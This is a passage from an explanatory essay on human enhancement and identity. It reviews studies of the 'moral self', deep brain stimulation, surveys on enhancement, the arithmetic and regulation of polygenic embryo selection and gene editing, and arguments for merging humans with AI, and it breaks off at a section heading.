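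Three other studies covered many more traits. In one, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person who took it. In another, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change in him had altered his "true self". In the third, 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body and rated how likely each trait was to go with it. Higher numbers in the table mean participants treated the trait as more central to the person.

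| Kind of trait | Pill (0 to 100) | Old friend (0 to 100) | Soul (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 62.3 | 4.73 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 | – |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 | 4.21 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 | 4.14 |
| Attention, planning and learning | – | 38.1 | – |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 | 2.36 |
| Body | – | – | 2.19 |

In the remaining study, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89 per cent of the trials that included it, intelligence in 38 per cent and messiness in 6 per cent.

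Memory scored lower on average than the philosophical tradition would suggest, but the scores varied widely. Participants thought a pill that removed cherished memories of time with one's parents would change a person by 53 per cent, against 22 per cent for memories of commuting. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69, against 19 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity mostly when they connect us with other people.

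This is encouraging for transhumanists, because many of the enhancements they want would affect abilities that participants considered fairly unimportant to identity. An old friend who had become better at multitasking scored 32, and one who had become racist scored 74. However, participants rated only small improvements, not ones as large as thinking a thousand times faster.

The basic finding seems solid. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of repeated psychology experiments, records a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025. But according to *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of later research, people who score higher on a test of psychopathic traits show the preference for morality less strongly or not at all.

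### Families who watched the change

Jim is fictional, but Strohminger and Nichols (2015) also surveyed 248 relatives of people with real brain diseases. They recruited the relatives through online support groups, and about three-quarters were the patient's spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy, honesty and self-restraint, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys muscle control.

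Relatives rated how severe the patient's symptoms were and how much the patient had changed in 15 moral traits and 15 other personality traits. They also answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Their ratings of whether the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases had interfered with daily life to about the same extent.

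Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how well each kind of change predicted perceived loss of identity after accounting for the others. On a scale where 0 means no connection, moral change scored 0.73, loss of language scored 0.15, and memory loss and change in the other personality traits both scored almost exactly 0. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, Strohminger concludes that a person can change quite a bit and still seem basically the same.

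The ALS families are good evidence for that conclusion, since they had seen drastic physical changes and mostly still recognised the person. The dementia families are a problem for the argument from gradual change. They had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier on average, and most relatives in the study saw the patient every day. Although the decline had been slow and they had watched nearly all of it, many felt that they were losing the person, so slowness was not enough to make the change feel continuous.

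One reason for caution is that relatives described the patient's former character from memory, and a husband who feels he has lost his wife may judge her present behaviour more harshly. Strohminger and Nichols tested a model in which a worsening relationship made the patient seem like someone else. It fitted less well than their own model, but they surveyed relatives only once, so the results can't show which change came first. The results also don't rule out a role for memory. In the Alzheimer's group alone, a sample of 114, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, which is too uncertain to count as a finding but not obviously zero.

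### Change for the better

Gage became crueller, and the philosopher Kevin Tobia wondered whether the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015), he gave each of 140 people one of two stories. In one, a kind man became cruel after the accident, and in the other a cruel man became kind. Participants then rated which of two characters they agreed with, on a scale from 1 (the one who thought the same man had changed) to 7 (the one who thought the original man no longer existed). The average was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and 2.61 for the man who became kind.

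A second experiment, with another 140 people, used Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan. Years later he asks her to release him. Tobia compared this with a version in which a young man opposed to socialism comes to favour giving the land away. The averages were 3.63 for the socialist who lost his ideals and 2.85 for the man who acquired them. This result is harder to interpret because participants also had to judge whether he could release his wife from her promise.

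Both differences are modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, and all four averages are on the side of "same person". *Investigating the Moral Self* describes work by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols in which moral change for better or worse disrupted impressions of identity more than memory loss did. The two results are compatible if a large moral improvement makes someone seem different, but less different than an equally large moral decline does.

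One explanation is that people believe everyone is good deep down. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) cite experiments in which adults described another person's "true self" as morally good. On that assumption, a cruel man who becomes kind has become more himself. Tobia finds the same pattern in Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily makes Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, brilliant. Some readers think the real Charlie emerges when he becomes brilliant, and they see his later decline as a kind of death, even though it returns him roughly to where he started.

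If approval affects these judgments, Bostrom's enhanced woman and her old friends could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether she is the same person. The impression that someone is still the same would then be poor evidence that their values have lasted, because it would partly depend on whether the observer likes the new values.

The woman's own attitude might matter too. In the Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe suggests that people might be more willing to call Gage the same man if he had knowingly embraced his new character. Enhanced people would presumably embrace theirs, as Gandhi does after each pill.

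### What people would change in themselves

People also hesitate to alter the traits they think make them who they are. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) report four studies in which they asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to identity, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Summarizing the paper on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson notes that few wanted more empathy or self-confidence, while more wanted better rote memory, mathematical ability and wakefulness.

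People's greater willingness to improve their memories than their characters seems a weak safeguard, because advertising can remove it. When an advertising line presented a drug as enabling the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, interest rose and the preference for less fundamental changes disappeared. A company selling implants could easily write a similar line. Some of the reluctance may also come from pride, as a commenter on Hanson's post suggested, because saying that you want more empathy comes close to admitting that you lack it.

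Deliberately changing one trait can also change others. William Chopik and his colleagues surveyed 414 volunteers every week while the volunteers tried to change their own personalities. People who became more empathetic also began to put more weight on liberal moral and political ideas (MSUToday, 2020). Chopik thought they might not have intended this. It is a mild, real example of value drift through a change that people chose, although many of the volunteers might well have approved of the result.

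People are not very good at predicting such drift. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change in the next. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in future. The mistake could cost them money, since people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see, today, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

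Someone who promises that she will keep her values after enhancement is making the same sort of prediction with less evidence. If thirty-year-olds underestimate how much an ordinary decade will change them, we should give little weight to their confidence about a decade with a brain implant. Her sincerity doesn't make her prediction more reliable, because the people in the study were presumably sincere too.

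Critics questioned how large the illusion is. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on people's memories of their former selves, which may exaggerate how much they have changed, and did not check anyone's predictions against how that person later changed. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues partly met this objection with data from a separate survey that had tested the same adults about ten years apart.

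The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which the journalist David Berreby describes. A person can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose each of her five favourites, such as her favourite food and her best friend, has a 40 per cent chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one will change is about 92 per cent. She could therefore predict no change for each of the five without being under any illusion. Ellenberg thought only the comparison of past and future personality avoided this problem, so the evidence about values is weaker than the headline result.

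### Patients with electrodes in their brains

Deep brain stimulation is the main source of evidence from people whose brains a device has altered. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery under the skin sends them regular electrical pulses. Doctors use the treatment mostly for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after deep brain stimulation surgery. The patients moved much better afterwards, but 19 of them said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. By contrast, when Sanneke de Haan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had received the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, several felt they had become more themselves. Patients and families can also disagree about whether the patient has changed. In a 2015 study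 by Catharine Lewis and colleagues, about 22 per cent of Parkinson's patients noticed a change in their own mood or personality, while about 44 per cent of caregivers noticed one in the patients.

Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in 2018 that writers on ethics had exaggerated these reports and treated them as accepted fact. Many articles asserted that stimulation changes personality, but few contained first-hand data, and they tended to cite the same handful of cases. The cause of a change is also hard to identify, because Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can both alter mood and motivation, and doctors often reduce the drugs after surgery. A patient who suddenly regains her independence may also unsettle a marriage that had adapted to her illness.

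These are strong reasons to doubt any estimate of how often stimulation changes personality, but weaker reasons to dismiss what patients say about themselves. A woman who feels like a stranger to herself has lost her sense of continuity, whether the electrodes, the drugs or her new circumstances caused it.

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues published a Dutch case in which a patient actually made the decision with his implant off. Stimulation let the 62-year-old man, who had severe Parkinson's disease, move again but made him manic, and his doctors could find no setting that restored movement without causing mania. With the stimulator off he was bedridden, but he could think clearly about his choice. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. His decision met the test of reflection without the device, and it shows that a person may knowingly accept a serious change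 of character to regain an ability.

### Implants, edited genes and uploads

The most recent large survey is from the United States. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, showed each of 5,556 adults one description of a technology and varied its features at random. The technology was an implant, a genetic change that children would inherit or one that they would not. It was cosmetic, medical or meant to raise productivity, and it either restored an ability or enhanced one. Its possible side effects were mild or severe.

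About 53 per cent said they would adopt it. Describing the same gain as an enhancement instead of a restoration lowered this by about five percentage points, as much as the prospect of severe side effects did. Genetic methods did not make people less willing to use the technology themselves, and if anything made them slightly more willing. Among those who read about a health or productivity benefit, about 28 per cent would refuse it however large the benefit. Those who would refuse tended to write about moral limits, human nature and dependence, while those who would accept wrote about usefulness.

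These refusals had little to do with wanting a ban, since only about 6 per cent of the whole sample favoured one, while 44 per cent wanted strict regulation and 32 per cent moderate regulation. People wanted stricter rules for changes that children would inherit. Riis and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2008. How morally acceptable people found a drug strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

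If these answers are any guide, far more people would start than the tenth of humanity that Bernal expected, but a large minority would stay as they were. That would count against the claim that humanity would change as a whole. The answers are hypothetical, though, and people often say in surveys that they would accept an implant when they would not go through with the surgery.

In 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues surveyed several thousand Americans about choosing embryos, which Immordino and colleagues did not ask about. Assuming that the service was free and safe and that they were already using in vitro fertilisation, 38 per cent were more likely than not to test embryos to improve a child's chance of attending a top college. The figure for editing an embryo with the same aim was 28 per cent. So people may be more reluctant to edit when the change is to a child.

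There is less evidence on uploading, and it is older. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) ran four studies in which people judged the morality of transferring a mind out of its body. People who were more easily sexually disgusted condemned it more, and those who knew more science fiction condemned it less. The same group reported in 2021 that people with more manipulative personalities approved of it more. These results measure approval, which may not match people's beliefs about whether the person survives. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27 per cent that it is survival. The question did not specify whether the replacement was gradual.

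### From short stories to posthumans

Most participants in the identity experiments judged whether somebody else was still the same person. Strohminger and Nichols point out that losing all your memories might leave you feeling unmoored while your friends still recognised you, and that competence may matter more when people judge themselves. A huge gain in intelligence could therefore disrupt a person's own sense of identity much more than these results suggest.

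The size of the change also makes these judgments difficult, because people judge continuity partly by what normally happens to the kind of thing they are judging. Molouki and Bartels (2017) give the example of a skunk, which we expect to be older, not younger, when we see it again. We know roughly how a friend changes between 25 and 65, but not how a friend normally changes between 65 and 650, or after most of her thinking has moved into a machine. Participants asked about such changes could only guess, and they would probably base their guesses on films.

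The experiments also did not vary how gradual the change was. Participants compared one "before" with one "after", and judging that someone is the same person is not quite the same as judging that the change was gradual. Researchers could test the claim more directly by describing the same total change to two groups, as a single jump for one and as a hundred small steps for the other. If the second group were more likely to say that the person was still the same, the steps would have affected their judgment without reducing the total change.

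## 2014 to 2026: what genetic selection and editing can do

Companies already sell the kind of embryo test that Michelle Meyer and her colleagues asked Americans about in 2023. For couples with five to ten embryos, recent estimates of the gain from selection range from about 2.5 to 7 IQ points. Editing an embryo's genes could in theory change much more, but most scientists still think it is too early to try in a pregnancy.

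### How a polygenic score works

A fault in a single gene causes Huntington's disease, but height and intelligence depend on thousands of variants, places in the genome where people's DNA differs, and each variant usually has a tiny effect. Researchers find these variants and estimate their effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with measurements of the trait. A person's polygenic score is the sum of the estimated effects, each multiplied by the number of copies of that variant the person has (none, one or two). According to *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), a common variant changes height by about a millimetre or less, but a score that combines some 12,000 variants has a standard deviation of about four centimetres.

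A score can be accurate even if nobody knows which variants affect the trait. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass from parent to child together, so one that has no effect can act as a marker for a neighbour that does. Some of a score's accuracy can also come from upbringing. People who carry variants associated with long schooling may raise their children among more books, and in a study of unrelated people, some of the effect of the books will look like an effect of the children's genes. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction can't help anyone choose between them. The fair test is whether siblings with higher scores do better than their brothers and sisters.

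To select an embryo, a clinic fertilises several eggs, grows the embryos for a few days and takes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA and calculates polygenic scores, and the clinic implants the embryo that scored highest. Clinics have used the same procedure to screen for single-gene diseases for over two decades. Aurea, the first girl or boy born after screening with polygenic scores, was born in 2020.

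### The arithmetic of choosing one embryo

The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

expected gain = *M* × *s*

where *M* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), *n* is the number of embryos, and *s* is the standard deviation, among sibling embryos, of the part of the trait that the score predicts. *M* is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

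IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 15², or 225. If a score explains half of this, it explains 112.5. About half of the predicted variance consists of differences between families, which don't help a couple choose among their own embryos. That leaves 56.25 within the family, which is a standard deviation of 7.5. The best of ten embryos should score about 1.54 standard deviations above their average, a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

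Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published this figure in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their results. The figure assumes a better score than anyone had in 2014 or has now. If a score explains a tenth of the variance, *s* falls to 3.35 and the best of ten embryos gains about 5 points. The table applies the formula to scores of different accuracy, assuming in each case that half the predicted variance lies within families.

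| Share of IQ variance explained | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 14% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the gain from selection than the one before. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60 per cent, and a typical round of treatment produces about five. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, gives similar figures and concludes that no one will produce "superbabies" simply by choosing from more embryos.

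### What real scores have achieved

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, simulated embryos from real genomes and applied the polygenic scores then available. With five embryos, choosing the one with the highest score raised IQ by about 2.5 points on average, roughly what the formula gives for a score that explains 4 per cent of the variance. With ten embryos, the gain was about 3 points, as The Scientist's *Selecting Embryos for IQ, Height Not Currently Practical* reported.

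These are averages, and a particular child could easily turn out below average for the family. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* describes a test on real families, which had ten children on average. The child with the highest score for height grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of them. Scores predict height much better than they predict IQ.

Researchers disagree about how much polygenic scores for IQ can improve. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, bases its upper limit on a large study of siblings, in which common variants accounted for about 14 per cent of the variance in IQ. Even with a perfect score based on those variants, selecting among ten embryos would gain only 6 IQ points, less than the 8 points by which a person's results typically differ when they take a test twice, 30 days apart.

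*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a considerably better score than Karavani and colleagues had. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, it explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in a reasoning test among unrelated people. In 4,642 pairs of siblings its effect was only about an eighth smaller, which implies a gain of nearly 6 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. The researchers then correct for random error in the test, which genes can't predict. The test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and a person's results on two occasions correlate at only about 0.6. After this correction, the score explains about 20 per cent of the variance in underlying ability, which implies a gain of about 7 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and between 5 and 6 from the best of five.

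The correction is reasonable in principle, since parents care about a child's ability, not her luck on one short test. It would also raise the sceptics' upper limit, which came from imperfect tests too. But the company that sells the score has not published the full method, so outsiders can't rebuild the score to check the result. The score also works less well for people of non-European descent. Its effect was about a third smaller in African Americans and about two-fifths smaller in East Asian Americans, though the second estimate came from only 136 people.

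Fertility treatment reduces the gain further, because the best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant or may be lost to miscarriage. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients. Selecting from ten embryos with a 2016 score was expected to add about 3 points, but the modelled gains for the two groups were only 0.4 and 0.7 points. Today's scores would do better, but patients, especially older ones, often have few healthy embryos to choose from.

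### Several generations in a dish

In 2009, Shulman suggested a way round the shortage of embryos, which he and Bostrom developed in their 2014 paper. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory picks the highest-scoring embryos, turns stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combines these to make new embryos. It repeats the cycle until the changes add up to a large one. Shulman and Bostrom thought each cycle might take six months or less. Ten cycles would take about five years, whereas ten ordinary human generations take about three hundred.

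The main obstacle is turning stem cells into working eggs or sperm, according to the encyclopedia entry *iterated embryo selection*. In 2016, Japanese researchers reported that they had turned mouse skin cells into eggs and bred healthy pups from them. Work on human cells has progressed more slowly, and iterated selection would need a method safe enough to use many times in a row.

It would also weaken the genetic tie between parents and child. To avoid inbreeding, a laboratory would probably start with many donors. If five rounds of fertilisation always joined unrelated lines, the final embryo would have 32 donors, each contributing about 3 per cent of its DNA. If a couple were two of those donors, each would be about as closely related to the baby as a great-great-great-grandparent usually is, even if one of them carried the pregnancy.

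Because the small steps would all take place in laboratory dishes, nobody would grow up between them, and families and doctors would have no chance to notice that something had gone wrong. In ordinary selection, if a score also promoted some unpleasant trait, people could see it in a generation of living children. Here the first child might already differ from the donors by several standard deviations.

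### Editing many genes at once

Gene editing can give an embryo variants that neither parent has. Visscher and colleagues modelled the effects of editing the ten variants that matter most for each of several diseases, assuming that these variants cause the diseases.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | After ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
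| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Five edits lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by about five standard deviations, because some strongly protective variants are so rare that almost nobody has them. According to Visscher and colleagues, a couple using embryo selection instead would need tens of thousands of embryos to move a trait by one standard deviation.

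They don't claim that anyone can do this yet, but they think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about thirty years. One obstacle is that editing, unlike selection, requires knowing which variants cause the trait, since changing a marker doesn't change the causal variant near it. In the model, ten edits made coronary artery disease about 32 times rarer, but only about 9.5 times rarer if the two most important targets were wrong. A wrong target might also affect another trait that no one was monitoring.

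Editing tools can also cut or alter DNA in the wrong place. Animal breeders can deal with this by editing cells in the laboratory, picking one that turned out well and cloning it. A company used this method to produce a pig with 69 edits, most of which disabled copies of the same viral sequence, and in 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted one of the pig's kidneys into a patient. Nobody has made dozens of edits to a human embryo and then produced a healthy child, and using the breeders' method on people would mean cloning them, which would raise objections of its own.

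The only confirmed births after human embryo editing came from He Jiankui's experiments in China. In 2018 he announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to try to make them immune to HIV. His work broke national regulations and the rules on informed consent, and he spent three years in prison. At the time nobody could tell whether the editing had introduced dangerous mutations that the girls might pass on. Newer methods such as base editing and prime editing are more precise but have not removed this worry.

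### Companies and laws

Genomic Prediction was one of the first companies to sell embryo scores. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* reports that it offered to flag embryos with a predicted IQ below 75 but would not identify those with a high predicted IQ. Its co-founder Stephen Hsu expected the public to demand selection for high IQ, and thought that another company would provide it if his did not. Another company did later offer selection for predicted education, household income and cognitive ability, according to USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*.

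*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinics. It is nevertheless legal in the United States. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be, and that companies rarely face consequences for misleading advertisements. Parents therefore have little protection if a company quotes them the gain from choosing among ten embryos when they have only three.

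Several startups now want to edit embryos. In June 2025 about a hundred people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss the future of reproduction, including ways to engineer smarter and stronger humans. Hsu told them that future historians would see the meeting as the moment humans took control of their own evolution. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three companies that had considered using embryo editing in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics.

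NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin's New York laboratory, where scientists test which editing tools can correct disease-causing mutations in stem cells taken from donated embryos. Nicole and Asaf Ezra are donors and have also invested in the company. Nicole has an inherited condition causing bowel growths that can become cancerous, and she had most of her large intestine removed at 13. The couple have tried to have a child by selecting embryos without her mutation, but they found only one and lost the pregnancy. Editing could help such couples by letting doctors repair affected embryos instead of discarding them, and even Habermas made an exception for serious disease.

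Tie says Origin is only interested in healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't believe such companies when they say this and thinks their real business is improving babies. Whatever the founders intend, learning to correct one mutation safely will solve part of the problem of making many edits. But correcting a known mutation only requires restoring the version most people already have, while enhancement would also require knowledge that nobody yet has about thousands of variants.

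Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, where Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such a trial. British law forbids clinics to implant embryos with altered DNA, apart from a narrow exception for preventing mitochondrial disease. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. The European Union's 2014 regulation on clinical trials bans gene therapy trials that would change the DNA a participant passes on. Origin hopes its data will eventually persuade Congress and foreign regulators to relent. Others fear that clinics will open in countries with weaker rules, and the law professor Alta Charo told NPR that she was very concerned about "genome-editing tourism".

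Laws on selection vary more. When Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported on the 2019 study, British law allowed embryo screening only for serious diseases, while some other countries had no specific rules.

### What else changes when one trait does

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so parents who select for one trait will tend to change others. Geneticists measure the overlap as a genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If two traits have a genetic correlation of 0.2 and selection raises the genetic part of the first by one standard deviation, the genetic part of the second will rise by 0.2 standard deviations on average. Depending on the second trait, this could improve health or increase the risk of a disease.

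The evidence on the side effects of selecting for intelligence is mixed. Carmi Lab warns that higher IQ is genetically correlated with the risks of anorexia and autism. A test of the new predictor in American children aged 9 and 10 looked for harmful side effects of this kind and mostly found the reverse. Children with higher scores had fewer psychotic-like symptoms, fewer signs of attention deficit disorder and slightly fewer autistic traits, if there was any difference at all in the last. This is reassuring but far from conclusive. The children compared were unrelated, so family background may explain part of the result, and most people who develop anorexia do so when they are older.

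Parents could use several scores at once to avoid bad combinations, but they would gain less on each trait. If they gave equal weight to *k* unrelated traits, the gain on each would be divided by the square root of *k*. A couple who could expect to gain 7 IQ points by selecting for intelligence alone would gain about 3.5 points if they also selected for three other traits.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts* describes a British analysis in which genetic variants associated with higher IQ in people who carried them tended to be associated with lower IQ in people whose parents carried them but did not pass them on. If this effect were real, the children of selected parents might lose some of the benefit. According to the analysis, unknown biases in the data are a more likely explanation, but the same biases could be distorting the scores that companies sell.

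Personality matters more to the argument about values. In the British sibling pairs, siblings whose new intelligence score was one standard deviation higher were on average about 0.05 standard deviations lower in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low. They were also slightly more satisfied with their friends, but not detectably happier. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so the child would on average be very slightly less anxious than a randomly chosen sibling. On this evidence, selecting for intelligence will barely change a child's temperament.

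Parents might also select for character directly. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* lists impulse control and personality type among the traits that scores could in principle predict. At present such scores would be weak. One study of children's behaviour found that common genetic variants accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance on average. Even with a perfect score based on those variants, choosing among ten embryos would move a trait by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

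Genes probably matter more to character than this suggests, because twin studies attribute a large part of the differences in personality to heredity, and some find the same for political and religious attitudes. Scores could therefore improve with more data, but that would take reliable measurements from a very large number of people, and honesty is much harder to measure than height. People who want to pass on kindness or a sense of justice will still have to do so mainly by raising their children.

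### One step per generation

A girl whose parents choose her as an embryo in 2026 will be 25 in about 2051, and may only then be thinking about having children. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

Her children will not necessarily inherit her full advantage, either. If her genes give her 7 extra points and her partner's parents did not select embryos, their children will inherit 3.5 of those points on average. The family can keep the full gain only if both partners come from selected embryos, and can add to it only by selecting again.

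Suppose that every couple in a line of descent did this and always gained 7 points, even though selection gradually uses up the genetic differences it depends on. Going from an IQ of 100 to 200 would take about 14 generations, or more than four hundred years. On a bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion scores that high, so probably nobody alive today does. At the 2.5 points that Karavani and colleagues found, it would take 40 generations, or about 1,200 years.

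## 2016 to 2026: what merging with AI amounts to so far

A family using embryo selection would need centuries to reach posthuman intelligence. Adults alive today could in principle merge with AI, which is the main attraction of merging for people who expect AI to overtake us within years. People use "merging" for three very different things. The first is constant reliance on AI tools through screens and speakers, which is already ordinary for hundreds of millions of people. The second is having an implant that exchanges signals with AI, and a small number of patients have implants that partly fit this description. The third is replacing brain tissue with artificial parts, as in gradual uploading, which nobody has undergone.

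### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain-computer interfaces, in 2016. In interviews around that time he said that people with smartphones were already cyborgs, because the phone and everything it connects to formed a third layer of the mind, on top of the cortex and the older, emotional parts of the brain. He thought the connection was too slow, since people take in a great deal through their eyes but send information out with two thumbs. If engineers made output fast enough, he thought, AI would become an extension of a person's will and not a rival to it. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, a long and enthusiastic account of the company, describes its aim as redefining "what future humans will be". Musk was still giving a similar reason in 2026. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports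 that he presented higher production of the implants as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry.

Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, made a different argument in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He wrote that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He therefore thought a merger was probably our best case, because it would put everyone on one team whose members cared about each other. Otherwise, humans might be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Altman thought the merger had begun a few years earlier and would be gradual, and remarked that gradual processes are hard to notice.

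The conclusion doesn't quite follow. People can be on the same team without sharing a mind, as married couples are, and people who had merged with AI could still fight each other or those who hadn't. *We're not in the merge* (Hudson, 2017) points out the further assumption that the machines will want to bring us with them.

In his 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, who spent years building AI, argued that competition between people would lead them to get brain chips. He said a colleague would get one first, and others would hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in. According to an excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he called the merger of humans and AI "the next major transition". Biologists use that phrase for events like the one in which an ancient cell took in a bacterium whose descendants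 became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. Phoenix's advice was to "eat the AI". But the bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone, so whether the comparison is encouraging depends on whether humans would be in the position of the cell or the bacterium.

Altman also co-founded Merge Labs. The Financial Times reported a valuation of $850 million in August 2025, before the company had fully launched, according to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*. OpenAI then joined its first large funding round. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes a long-term mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" with interfaces that would carry much more information per second. Merge Labs says it hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without electrodes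 in brain tissue. These are plans, and OpenAI's announcement contains no measurements. Ray Kurzweil, who predicted nanobots in the brain by the 2030s, has joined another startup, Subsense, which wants people to take in nanoparticles through the nose. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said, as quoted in Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

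### Relying on AI without an implant

Altman argued that the merger had already started because phones direct what we do and when, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines determine what we think. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him toward. His examples describe influence well, but influence alone is not a merger, since a casino also influences its customers.

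The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a stricter test in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, much as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can use it easily, trusts its contents without checking, and wrote them down because he had accepted them as true.

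An AI assistant on a phone passes the first two tests. It does worse on the third, since assistants still make mistakes and a sensible user checks anything important. It fails the fourth, because most of what it tells the user is new to her. Its maker can also suddenly change how it behaves, which nobody could do to Otto's notebook. By this standard, someone who asks an AI for advice all day is consulting a well-informed adviser rather than merging with it. She comes closer to merging with it if it stores her own notes and plans and she stops checking them.

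Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in favour of merging, describes a spectrum with writing near the beginning. Before writing, people could hardly follow a long chain of reasoning because they couldn't look back at their earlier thoughts. Writing therefore changed what people could think, and it required no surgery. If relying on writing counts as merging, then the merger began thousands of years ago and most of us approve of it. But that approval is then of little help in deciding whether to put AI in our heads.

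### Implants that read signals

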